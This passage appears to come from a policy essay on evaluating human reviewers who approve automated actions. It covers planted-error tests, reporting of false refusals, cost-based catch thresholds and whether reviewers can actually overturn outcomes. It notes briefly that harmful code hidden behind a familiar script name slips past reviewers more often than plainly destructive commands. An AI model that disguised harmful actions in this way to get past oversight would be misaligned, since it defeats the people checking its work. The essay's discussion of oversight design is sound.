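A company could make its reviewers look better by planting obvious errors. Players of the informal browser game described earlier caught plainly destructive commands far more often than harmful code behind a familiar script name. Someone independent should choose the errors, drawing on real incidents where possible. The company should also have to report how many acceptable actions its reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

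No single pass mark would suit every use. If each review costs $0.83 and one action in a thousand is harmful, reviewers need to catch about 8% of harmful actions to justify the cost when the loss is $10,000, and about 41% when it is $2,000. Even a reviewer who meets the mark may add little if an automatic check would catch nearly all the same errors. Instead of setting a pass mark, regulators could require companies to publish the catch rate for each kind of harmful action and compare it with that of the best automatic alternative.

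No such test can show that a reviewer has the authority to act. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop targets that discourage scrutiny. An inspector could examine how often managers overturn refusals and whether a refusal changes the outcome. If a recruiter spots a mistaken rejection but can't reopen the application, the applicant still doesn't get the interview.
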